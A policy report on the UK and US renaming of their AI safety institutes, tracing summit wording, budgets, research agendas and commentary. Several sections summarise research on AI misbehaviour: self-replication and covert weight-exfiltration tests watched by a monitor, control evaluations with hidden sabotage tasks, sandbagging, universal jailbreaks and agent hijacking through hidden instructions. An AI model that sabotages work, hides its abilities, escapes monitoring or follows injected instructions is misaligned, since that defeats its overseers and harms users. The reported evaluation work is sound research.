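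The counts cover only the main text, excluding headings, footnotes, lists of signatories, titles of documents and events, and names of bodies. "AI Safety Summit" and "AI safety institutes" therefore do not count. Plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" count, but "cybersecurity", "safeguards" and "innovative" do not. Rates per 1,000 words make the four comparable. The Bletchley signatories, for example, used "safe" or "safety" 14 times in 1,135 words, or 12.3 times per 1,000.

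| Uses per 1,000 words (number of uses) | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 12.3 (14) | 10.3 (7) | 6.3 (5) | 0 (0) |
| secure, security | 0.9 (1) | 1.5 (1) | 2.5 (2) | 3.4 (3) |
| risk | 15.9 (18) | 5.9 (4) | 1.3 (1) | 0 (0) |
| innovation, opportunity | 4.4 (5) | 5.9 (4) | 5.0 (4) | 4.5 (4) |
| Length in words | 1,135 | 682 | 793 | 891 |

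Use of the word "risk" fell earlier and faster than use of "safety". By the Seoul summit, when Biden was still in office, the frequency of "risk" had dropped by almost two thirds, while that of "safety" had hardly changed. The Paris statement still used "safety" five times but mentioned only one risk, to information integrity.

In the bottom row, "innovation" and "opportunity" were about as common in New Delhi as at Bletchley, even though talk of danger had disappeared. This is more surprising, because Vance had wanted governments to talk about opportunity instead of safety, and many people described the summits as moving from one to the other.

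Use of "voluntary", which is not in the table, grew much more. Under the same counting rule, the word does not appear in the Bletchley or Seoul texts and appears once in the Paris statement. It appears nine times in the New Delhi declaration, or 10.1 times per 1,000 words, which is almost exactly the rate of "safety" in the Seoul text. This supports Brookings' explanation of the American signature more than it supports the idea that the United States had become keener on international agreements.

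These numbers are small, and one more use of "security" in New Delhi would have raised its rate from 3.4 to 4.5. They also depend on which texts one chooses. The table leaves out the ministers' statement from Seoul, which had much more detail on weapons and human oversight, because the other summits had no real equivalent. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, on Sunil Abraham's website, covers a wider set of documents from each summit and shows a change in the same direction, with 82 uses of "safe" or "safety" for Bletchley, 38 for Seoul, 6 for Paris and none for New Delhi. Those totals partly reflect how much each host published, and some of the site's other figures look doubtful. For instance, it records no use of "open" in New Delhi, although the declaration refers to "open-source" AI.

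A count also doesn't capture meaning. The only "security" in the Bletchley Declaration is food security. A reader who saw only the table could take the word to mean protection against hackers, which the declaration calls "cybersecurity". In the New Delhi text, "trustworthy and robust" may cover some of what earlier signatories meant by "safe".

The signatories also differed. Ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul text, most of them American allies with similar policies, while the New Delhi declaration had to be acceptable to ninety countries. A country's signature is a poor guide to its policy at home. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia all endorsed a declaration without the word "safety" but kept the word in the names of their own institutes.

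## What the renamed institutes did in their first year

By the time of the New Delhi summit, Britain's institute had worked under its new name for a year and the American center for eight months. Their work is better evidence than their names of what the two governments wanted. Britain's institute dropped bias as a subject, but it grew and raised a lot of money for research on AI systems that might escape control. The American center took on many more tasks with about the same budget, and its best-known publications compared Chinese models with American ones. Neither body gained any power over AI companies.

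| Measure | Britain before February 2025 | Britain to spring 2026 | United States before June 2025 | United States to spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £100m to start the Taskforce in 2023 | £66m a year | $10m in 2024 | $10m to $11m in the 2026 financial year |
| Staff | Over 30 technical staff | Over 100 technical staff | Not public | Not public; perhaps about 30 |
| Leadership | Ian Hogarth as chair | Hogarth as chair; interim director from GCHQ | Elizabeth Kelly, until February 2025 | Chris Fall, from April 2026 |
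| Power over companies | None | None | None | None |
| Company agreements | Voluntary access to models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others | Government memoranda with those three and Cohere | Anthropic and OpenAI | Also Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| Main risk areas | Weapons, cyber-attacks, autonomy, safeguards, effects on society including bias | Much the same without bias, plus crime | Weapons and cyber-attacks, with other agencies; synthetic content | Weapons, cyber-attacks, hijacked AI agents, Chinese censorship |
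| Publications | Methods, case studies, a joint test with the US | Research agenda, Trends Report, papers; many test results not public | Draft guidance, a joint test with Britain | Evaluations of Chinese models, guidance on testing |

### Money, staff and leaders

Britain's institute has much more funding than the other. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. An earlier description by the institute listed just over 30. The institute also has priority access to a large share of Britain's public computing power for AI.

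The institute's funding looks secure, but the government did not plan for much more growth. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the institute would receive £240 million. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* later listed the same sum in a settlement for the four financial years from 2026/27. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the current budget.

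Ministers had also considered giving the institute more independence. In its briefing *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), the law firm Osborne Clarke expected the institute to leave the science department and become an arm's-length body. A year later, the institute was still part of the department, which was also working with Anthropic on public services.

The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. But the head of research, Chris Summerfield, is a neuroscientist who led the societal impacts team before the renaming, and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from AI research. Pay limits whom the institute can hire. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and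 many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

In the United States, the 2026 budget agreement set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including "up to" $10 million for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The US AI Safety Institute had also started with $10 million in 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from NIST's budget and policy offices, puts the center's funding at $11.0 million.

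The British budget is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used, or eight times the center's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimated it at almost six times the center's, and said that Britain's institute had more than three times the staff. If the staff comparison is based on the hundred or so people in London, the center has about 30.

The center's budget was too small for its workload. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the work the administration had asked the center to do would cost up to $84 million. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a congressional hearing in January 2026 that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In April, members of the House asked the appropriations committee for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI work, arguing that it would help the United States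 keep its lead in AI (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

The administration then asked Congress to raise the center's budget to $28.0 million for 2027, while proposing to cut the laboratory programmes of NIST, its parent agency, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. According to Gates and Szakal's slides, the increase is meant to help the center speed up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, lead testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and analyse Chinese models. As of June 2026, Congress had not decided.

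In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the center's director and replaced him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes a department official who thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction. According to Transformer, the White House removed him, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the energy department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Mitchell, writing for the conservative Daily Signal, still described the center as the government's "safety-centered" AI organisation, ten months after Lutnick had removed "safety" from its name.

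### What Britain's institute studied

When ministers renamed the AI Security Institute, they said it would focus on risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, is much broader. Most of its eleven lines of research address dangers either from people who misuse AI or from the behaviour of the models themselves. The six subjects of testing in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, can be divided the same way.

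| | Misuse by people | Models' own behaviour | Effects on society | Research methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agenda, 11 lines of research | 4 (36%) | 3 (27%) | 2 (18%) | 2 (18%) |
| Trends Report, 6 subjects | 3 (50%) | 2 (33%) | 1 (17%) | 0 |

Misuse ranks first in both by a small margin. Its four lines of research are cyber-attacks, dual-use science, crime, and the safeguards companies build to stop misuse. Autonomous systems, control and alignment make up the other large group.

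This is a rough measure, because a list of subjects doesn't show how many people work on each. The institute also withheld the details of its work on dual-use science, which covers chemistry and biology. Some tests serve both purposes, because a model that can break into a company's network could help a criminal or use the same skill to escape its developer's control.

The autonomous systems team studies whether a model could copy itself across the internet. Staff break this ability into smaller ones and write a test for each. In one test, a model has to do a legitimate job while secretly sending out an AI model's weights, and a second model watches for anything suspicious.

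The control team assumes that a model may try to do harm and studies whether its developer would stop it. The researchers built copies of the kind of code and computer systems that leading developers use. They give a model an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one, such as stealing secrets or sabotaging safety research, and measure how often monitoring catches the harmful activity. They also wanted to borrow ideas from traditional security, which guards against human threats. This work is probably the clearest case of the institute fitting loss of control under its new name, because it treats the model like an employee who might steal.

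The alignment team works on making models that would not attempt harm in the first place. Its initial goal was to keep AI systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence". As part of this work, the researchers look for mathematical proofs that a training process, if it fully runs its course, must produce a system with some property, such as giving honest answers. They then need separate evidence, from theory and experiments, that real training gets that far. This work concerns systems that did not exist in 2025, so it would have been hard to justify under the American instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks".

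None of the eleven lines of research is about bias. In 2024 the institute tested whether a model gave poorer teenagers different career advice. The 2025 agenda also mentions career advice, but the question is now whether following a model's advice is good or bad for people's wellbeing.

The institute kept one subject close to politics, which was how well chatbots change people's opinions. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute studied this in an experiment with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*. Ministers had said that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. The study is compatible with that statement, because researchers can measure how persuasive a model is without deciding which opinions it should be allowed to express.

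### The alignment grants

The institute's first grants under its new name matched the ministers' description. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on AI misuse and on protecting critical systems. That same month, however, the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* listed developers losing control of highly intelligent systems among the "security risks" the institute wanted to reduce.

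The Alignment Project, launched by the institute in July 2025, was much larger and dealt entirely with models' own behaviour. Applicants had to address one of two questions set out in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger "our collective security", even if they attempt them, and how to build systems that do not attempt them. Safety researchers in 2023 would have recognised both questions, though perhaps not the phrase "collective security".

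The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced grants to 60 in February 2026. One went to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, for an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in plain language. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems behaving as intended, and physicists at Stanford are working on a training method with more predictable results.

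The programme's funding had grown from £15 million to £27 million, much of it from outside the British government. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division also contributed. Companies that build AI systems are helping to pay for research on how to control them, which is reasonable but makes the programme partly dependent on their goodwill. Canada's and Australia's AI Safety Institutes were also partners, so the institutes worked together despite their different names.

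David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, spoke of "strong safety foundations" when he announced the grants at the New Delhi summit, and said that safety must be "baked into" AI from the outset. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also repeated the economic argument ministers had used for the renaming, that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. But the government endorsed the summit's declaration, which did not use the word "safety".

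The programme may have only one round. In February the AI Security Institute said it would take new applications that summer, but it later wrote on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It still expected to offer other research grants.

### What the British tests found

The Frontier AI Trends Report compiled results from two years of tests on more than 30 models. The institute presented them as trends and mostly did not identify the models, because it did not want to rank companies. Kyle had told the Munich conference that the government could not publicly discuss the results of such tests, so the report was more open than he had promised.

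In biology and chemistry, the staff wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject and gave them to people with doctorates, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models did worse than these experts in biology in 2022, but by 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than the experts. In a more practical study, people without scientific training tried to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who used an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan compared with those who had only the internet. This is better evidence of danger than a test score, though turning a workable plan into a weapon would still take much more work.

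Models' cyber skills also improved quickly. They completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and half two years later. They still struggled with a simulated attack on a whole network, which required them to complete several stages in a row. But by May 2026, according to The New York Times, the institute had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours.

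When the institute tested safeguards, it found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests, for every system it tried. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes for one model and over 7 hours for another released six months later. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, so the difference seems to come from how much work a company puts into its defences.

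The best model in early 2023 passed less than 5% of a set of simplified tests for self-replication, a loss-of-control risk. By summer 2025, two models passed more than 60%. They did well at getting money and computing power, but poorly at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The institute concluded that they were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world.

The researchers also looked for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Models could do this when told to, but the institute had not caught any doing it unprompted. That is only moderately reassuring, because its detection methods became less accurate with a larger model and a harder task.

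These results are evidence of both severe risks that "AI safety" had covered, misuse and loss of control, and the institute continued to measure both. The evidence on misuse is stronger because people already use models and some of them want to do harm, whereas the tests for loss of control measure abilities that no model had used to escape.

### Chinese models and AI agents

The American center's most prominent publication was NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that the center had built with universities and other agencies.

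| Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | That model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
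| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January |

Of these six findings, three are about competition (performance, cost and adoption), two are about security and one is about political content. None is about biological weapons or loss of control.

The twelvefold difference in hijacking is probably the most useful result for anyone choosing a model, especially a company that plans to connect an AI agent to its own systems. An agent reads emails, web pages and files while it works, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. In the center's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

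Lutnick concluded more broadly that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support the first claim for the models and tasks the center chose. They support the second less well, because they show that DeepSeek's models were badly defended but don't show that every foreign model is. The 8% figure for American models reflects only one common jailbreaking technique. The British institute's experts, who had more time and devised their own attacks, got past the safeguards of every model they tested, including American ones.

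The center also tested newer Chinese models. In November 2025 it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released that month, and found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the model was strong in mathematics, software and natural science but about eight months behind the best American ones. Such estimates are useful for security because they suggest how long the United States has before a dangerous ability in an American model appears in a Chinese one that anyone can download.

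AI agents became a separate area of work for both institutes. By spring 2026 NIST had started an initiative to ensure that agents work securely for their users, can work with one another, and are trusted enough for people to adopt them. Britain's institute ran a public competition to hijack agents, and Beaumont reported that a joint exercise with the security company Gray Swan had found 62,000 vulnerabilities. This work was "AI security" in the narrow sense used in the British institute's founding paper, which is protecting an AI system from attackers. It was one area where the two bodies' interests clearly overlapped.

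The center also kept the TRAINS taskforce, through which government agencies jointly test AI models for national security risks. Its first members included 10 of the energy department's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

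The center also made agreements with more companies. The institute had signed its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, and by May 2026 a section of the Commerce Department's website described others with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the department then removed that section without explanation.

The center also continued to cooperate with other countries, although its list of tasks did not include this. NIST publicised the Network's first list of testing practices in early 2026. The fuller guidance that followed in July builds mostly on a NIST document, according to UK AISI, so the American center still had considerable influence on how the other institutes test models.

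### What stopped

The clearest loss in the United States was work on synthetic content. The center's task list omitted it, and so did NIST's budget officials when they explained in 2026 why the center needed more money. Work on fairness also disappeared, and the center's only published measure of bias concerned Chinese propaganda.

American work on loss of control is harder to trace. Biden had asked the institute to test how well models act on their own, and the 2025 action plan called for research on controlling AI systems. The 2026 budget request mentions neither subject. It names only cyber, chemical and biological threats, though it introduces them with "including", so the list may not be complete. The center may have tested for autonomy under its confidential agreements with companies. But in public, the two governments had diverged more on this subject than on any other, even though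 both had replaced the word "safety".

The main topic the British institute dropped was bias, which it replaced with other social questions. It planned to study overreliance on AI, market instability caused by many AI agents trading with one another, threats to jobs, and the mass spread of AI-generated content. This last topic overlaps with work the Americans had dropped. When ministers announced the new name, they had promised research on AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and the institute considered this as well.

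### The missing AI bill

The British institute's larger budget did not bring it more influence over the law. The best test is a bill that the Labour Party promised before taking office in July 2024. Its manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, Kyle had said in February 2024 that Labour would create a statutory code requiring companies to share information from their safety tests.

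Such a code would have changed the institute's position more than any new name. The institute depends on companies for access to their models. It says they give it "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reports that its researchers are not told how the leading models are trained. A legal duty to share information could have resolved this. Osborne Clarke said in June 2025 that there was "every chance" the institute would have a key role if the government did legislate.

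In March 2025, after the renaming, ministers still said that they intended to legislate and would consult the public. That July an MP asked Kyle whether he planned to give the institute statutory powers. His junior minister, Feryal Clark, began her answer by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point where people use them. This position hardly addresses the most powerful models, which were the subject of the manifesto pledge.

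On 13 May 2026 King Charles opened a new session of Parliament and announced 37 bills, none of them meant to regulate AI. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026), published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called AI legislation "conspicuously absent". One of the bills, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would instead let businesses test new AI products while the government temporarily relaxes existing rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026).

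The new name probably did not cause the delay, since ministers were still promising a bill after the institute was renamed. By then the government talked about AI mainly as a source of growth, and it was willing to pay for research into severe risks but not yet to impose duties on the companies that create them. Both the new name and the delay are consistent with that position.

No law lets the institute compel companies to act, so its influence on them depends on persuasion and the quality of its work. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies "try to fix" the problems his team finds and report back. In spring 2026 the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute could show OpenAI how, but it could not require the company to fix the fault or delay a release.

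## What the change of words was taken to mean

Most interpretations of the new names appeared within weeks of each announcement, before the renamed bodies had published much. Critics said governments were putting growth and rivalry with China ahead of safety, and officials replied that the work had not changed. Some researchers and campaigners accepted that the main tests were continuing but objected to what governments had dropped. Business groups welcomed the change as an end to excessive caution. A few people who worry about catastrophic risks also welcomed it, because they thought "security" could win support that "safety" no longer could.

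Some of these views are compatible. A business lobbyist and a civil rights campaigner could agree about what Britain had stopped studying and disagree only about whether it mattered. The sharper disagreements are about what governments would do next with their budgets, tests and laws.

### Demotion

Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at Harvard Kennedy School, and two Harvard students made the fullest case that safety had lost its priority. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) called the American renaming a pivot between "two competing visions for AI governance". In one, governments reduce long-term risks and answer to the public. In the other, they put innovation, speed and competitiveness first. Carvão and his co-authors conceded that security work is easier to measure, but called it potentially narrow because "safety"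 implies a wider commitment to reducing harm.

Carvão and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's March 2025 request that the White House turn the institute into a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government. The center became industry's main contact that June, but Biden had already given the Commerce Department that role in October 2024.

In an analysis of the 10,068 public comments on the AI Action Plan, close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while a minority (41%) of submissions from large technology companies supported "accelerationism", or developing AI as fast as possible. People who answer a government consultation are not a representative sample of the public, but the administration did receive many requests for more oversight.

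A month earlier, Carvão had been much more positive. The day after Lutnick's announcement, Carvão wrote that the new center might be a "positive step", praised its work on standards, and asked Congress to fund it permanently. Carvão's main doubt was "whether security will be enough for a safe future". The center's official tasks had not changed by July, but the later article also discussed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which had just been dropped from a budget bill. The case for demotion therefore rested on the administration's wider policy as well as the new name.

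That wider policy gives the argument considerable support. Around the time of the Paris summit, Vance wrote in a post quoted by Transformer that AI's risks were either "overstated" or "difficult to avoid". According to Axios, the American institute took no part in the summit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, went further than Carvão, calling the meeting "centrally coordination against AI Safety".

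The evidence about Britain is weaker. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, says that Britain moved its policies away from safety to align with American priorities, and that this shift became prominent when Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. But the statement hardly dealt with severe risks. Mowshowitz thought it "actively harmful" and said Britain was right to refuse.

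A more cautious version appeared in May 2026 in *Position* (2026), a paper about how far tests can verify claims that AI is safe. The paper accepts that each renaming and each new summit title had its own cause, but argues that they all moved away from checking for catastrophic risks before release as the main public theme. This version doesn't require a coordinated plan, so evidence of separate causes doesn't refute it. However, it concerns how governments presented their work, which they could change without cancelling any tests.

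### The same work

Kyle and Hogarth had said that the British institute's priorities had always been about security. Several people outside government agreed that the names mattered less than the headlines suggested. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the institute could change its name but had to carry on its work. Carson was asking for continuity more than reporting it. In the United States, FedScoop found that the rhetoric had changed but that several activities, including the American institute's core responsibilities, had carried over from the Biden administration.

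Mark MacCarthy, an adjunct professor at Georgetown University, argued in Tech Policy Press that the old name had been misleading. According to MacCarthy, governments adopted the "malleable" term "AI safety" in 2023 so they could work on national security and disinformation while placating people who feared human extinction. The institutes then concentrated on what MacCarthy called real risks. In late 2024, for example, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. But the word "safety" made many people think the institutes were mainly worried about extinction, and in MacCarthy's view Britain's new name corrected that mistake.

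MacCarthy was right that much of the testing continued, but the British institute's work changed less than that account implied. The institute kept studying how AI systems might escape human control, a danger MacCarthy considered far-fetched, and soon raised millions of pounds for research on it.

Another, less flattering argument was that little had changed. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) quotes Chris Sestito, chief executive of the AI security company HiddenLayer, as saying that everything done so far had been "largely ineffective anyway". If so, a new name could not do much damage. Sestito was probably too dismissive of the tests, which had found real weaknesses in companies' safeguards, but neither institute had been able to make a company fix them.

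### Narrowing

The best evidence that governments had narrowed their idea of safety comes from their own texts. Britain had excluded bias from its institute's work, and NIST had removed "AI fairness" from its research agreement. Transformer reported that Politico had also found changes to the British institute's website, which no longer mentioned AI causing "unequal outcomes" or "harming individual welfare". The institute had also stopped giving "public accountability" as a reason for evaluating models and instead cited keeping the public "safe and secure".

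The Center for AI Policy considered malfunction the more serious omission. It said that Britain's new remit covered only harms with "a clear perpetrator", and compared this to worrying about who flies an airplane while ignoring whether the airplane is safe. An AI system that runs a water supply or an electricity grid could fail badly without anyone attacking it. But Kyle's speech the same day covered risks from the models themselves. The objection fits the U.S. Commerce Department's AI center better, because the department left autonomy off its list.

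The AI Now Institute was more concerned about the security checks that the change might add. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said that large AI companies had recently announced plans to bring their models into national security work. These models are vulnerable to cyber-attacks, and an adversary might extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate such problems, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could give the models "a clean chit before they are ready". She also wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. The government had announced its agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name.

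Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, explain what a proper safety check would involve. In older industries, society first decides how much risk it will accept from a technology. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers must then show with evidence that a particular system in a particular use stays within such a limit. Under the strictest standard reliability level the paper describes, a safety system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

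Evaluators of general AI models measure what a model can do, usually without a specific use in mind or a limit that the public has agreed on. Khlaaf and West criticise the British institute and a US defence task force for relying on such "capabilities evaluation". A high score on a set of general questions does not show that a model is reliable enough to help choose military targets.

The two researchers do not want to return to "AI safety" as governments used it in 2023 either. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations had already weakened the word "safety" by applying it to hypothetical abilities and intentions. That made it easier for Vance to reject "hand-wringing about safety" and ask for "reliable power plants" in the next sentence, although power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering. The argument about language is convincing, but there is little evidence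 that Britain's institute would help bring AI into the armed forces. It had a partner in the defence ministry, but none of the eleven lines of research in its 2025 agenda is about approving models for military use.

### Correction

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that had praised Vance's speech, called Biden's approach to AI "fundamentally fear-based". It objected to White House documents that described algorithms as unsafe, biased and a threat to Americans' rights. Its main argument was that caution also carries risks. If rules hold back American and European companies, it said, autocratic states such as China could gain more of the world's technology markets and more influence over what people can say. On this argument, a government that cares about security has a reason to regulate less.

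The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, agreed. Richards (2025), a policy director there, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue, and cited the new name of Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that other countries also saw the need to "reframe the conversation". The Chamber wanted governments to rely mostly on existing laws. It was particularly worried about proposed laws in Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia, and asked Congress for a single national strategy focused on opportunity.

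Britain was a poor example for the Chamber's purposes because it was still promising more regulation at the time of the renaming. According to Transformer, Kyle had told The Times the weekend before that the government still planned to make leading AI companies submit their models for testing before release, and he was confident that Trump would not object.

The case for a correction also depends on how strict earlier policy had been. R Street's point about costs is much stronger against the EU's AI Act, which can impose obligations on companies, than against a small American testing body that relied on voluntary agreements. Those who welcomed the change did not all want the same correction. MacCarthy was glad to see less talk of extinction but said it would be "unfortunate" if governments neglected bias too.

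### Translation

On the day Britain announced the renaming, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, wrote there that it was "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks", the opposite of what its critics took it to mean. He argued that people had pressed governments in 2023 to include bias and ethics in "AI safety", and that Republicans then opposed the whole package because they disliked one part of it. He considered bias an important problem but "politically intractable in the near future", so he thought Britain was sensible to put the work on severe risks under a less divisive name. He expected other governments to do the same.

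Hashim described the renaming as mostly an attempt to "suck up to Trump", but it could still protect useful work. The same newsletter quotes Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, who said that the "highest-level existential risk" from AI included helping someone build a biological weapon or hack in a way that endangers national security. The Bletchley signatories had called these "safety risks", but Obernolte was also trying to remove "safety" from the American institute's name.

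Some proposals also kept the old purpose under a new title. The Federation of American Scientists published a plan for a national center for "Reliability and Security", but its first recommendation was to create an enlarged center that would "Lead National AI Safety".

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thought a new name could signal a change of agenda but could not replace one. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he imagined "Paulus, head of AI security", asking Congress for limits on openly released models and warning about loss of control. Lawmakers would soon notice his resemblance to "Saulus, head of AI safety", and ask what the difference was. Paulus could hardly answer that "security sounds great to Republicans". Leicht saw little discussion of which policies safety advocates were willing to give up.

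Hashim could answer that Britain had given something up, because it no longer studied bias. Leicht's objection applies more to campaigners than to governments, because campaigners have to persuade officials who may recognise an old proposal. A minister who already supports the work may only need a name that allies will tolerate. The objection is stronger in Washington, where Leicht thought that Republicans associated safety policy with Democrats, who did little to defend it.

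### Election, growth, China and censorship

Commentators proposed four main causes for the change in wording, and the dates fit some better than others. The most obvious is the American election, since Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI order and revoked it on his first day. Yet some members of Congress had wanted to drop "safety" before he took office. Obernolte's bipartisan AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have established a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", passed its committee in 2024, according to Axios. And until days before the June announcement, the Trump administration was planning to keep "safety" in the name. So the election made a new name more likely, but neither party had a consistent position on the word.

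Growth was a motive on both sides of the Atlantic, and France's choice of "Action" in spring 2024 shows that this motive was not only a response to Trump. But a government that wants growth does not necessarily neglect safety. Kyle began the written statement on the renaming with plans for AI companies to create wealth, then said that "none of that is possible" unless Britain reduces the risks. Growth also does not explain why Britain chose "security", since a government that cared only about growth could have put "innovation" in the name, as Washington did.

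Competition with China explains the American center's new tasks better than it explains its new name. Biden had also wanted to keep the United States ahead, and said so in the title of his October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, yet that memorandum gave work to an institute with "safety" in its name. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made the rivalry more urgent and helps explain why the American and British governments soon wanted to test foreign models. In Britain, Kyle wrote of the democratic world "rallying together to maintain our leadership in AI".

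The supposed link with censorship best explains why the word "safety" itself became a problem. In February 2025 Sestito told Axios that people might come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as they had with social media moderation, although AI safety also included keeping nuclear secrets out of models. Lutnick made almost the same connection in June. The link would also explain why British ministers promised that their institute would not work on freedom of speech, even though that had not been among its subjects. The Center for AI Policy blamed the term's broader meaning, because some people now used "AI safety" to cover emotional harm, a "highly partisan issue". Governments could have dropped those subjects and kept the word, as the organisers of the Seoul summit largely did with bias, but by 2025 a new name was a quicker way to show Washington that they had dropped them.

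### Harm without an enemy

Securitisation is political scientists' term for treating an issue as a matter of national security. A politician or another influential figure presents something as a threat to survival, and if the audience accepts this, the government can justify measures that would otherwise be hard to defend. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 texts about AI from American government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and news outlets. It distinguishes describing a danger as a threat, with an enemy and an urgent need for exceptional measures, from describing it as a risk. Harm described as a risk may have many causes and no clear enemy, so governments try to prevent it, often through ordinary regulation.

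The researchers labelled passages by subject and counted how often two labels occurred together. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times but with "adversary" only once, while "militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times. They found that Biden's 2023 order mainly used the language of risk. These findings suggest that officials who start to talk about adversaries may also talk less about rules. The evidence is limited, because the sample is small and the researchers submitted the article in November 2024, before either institute changed its name.

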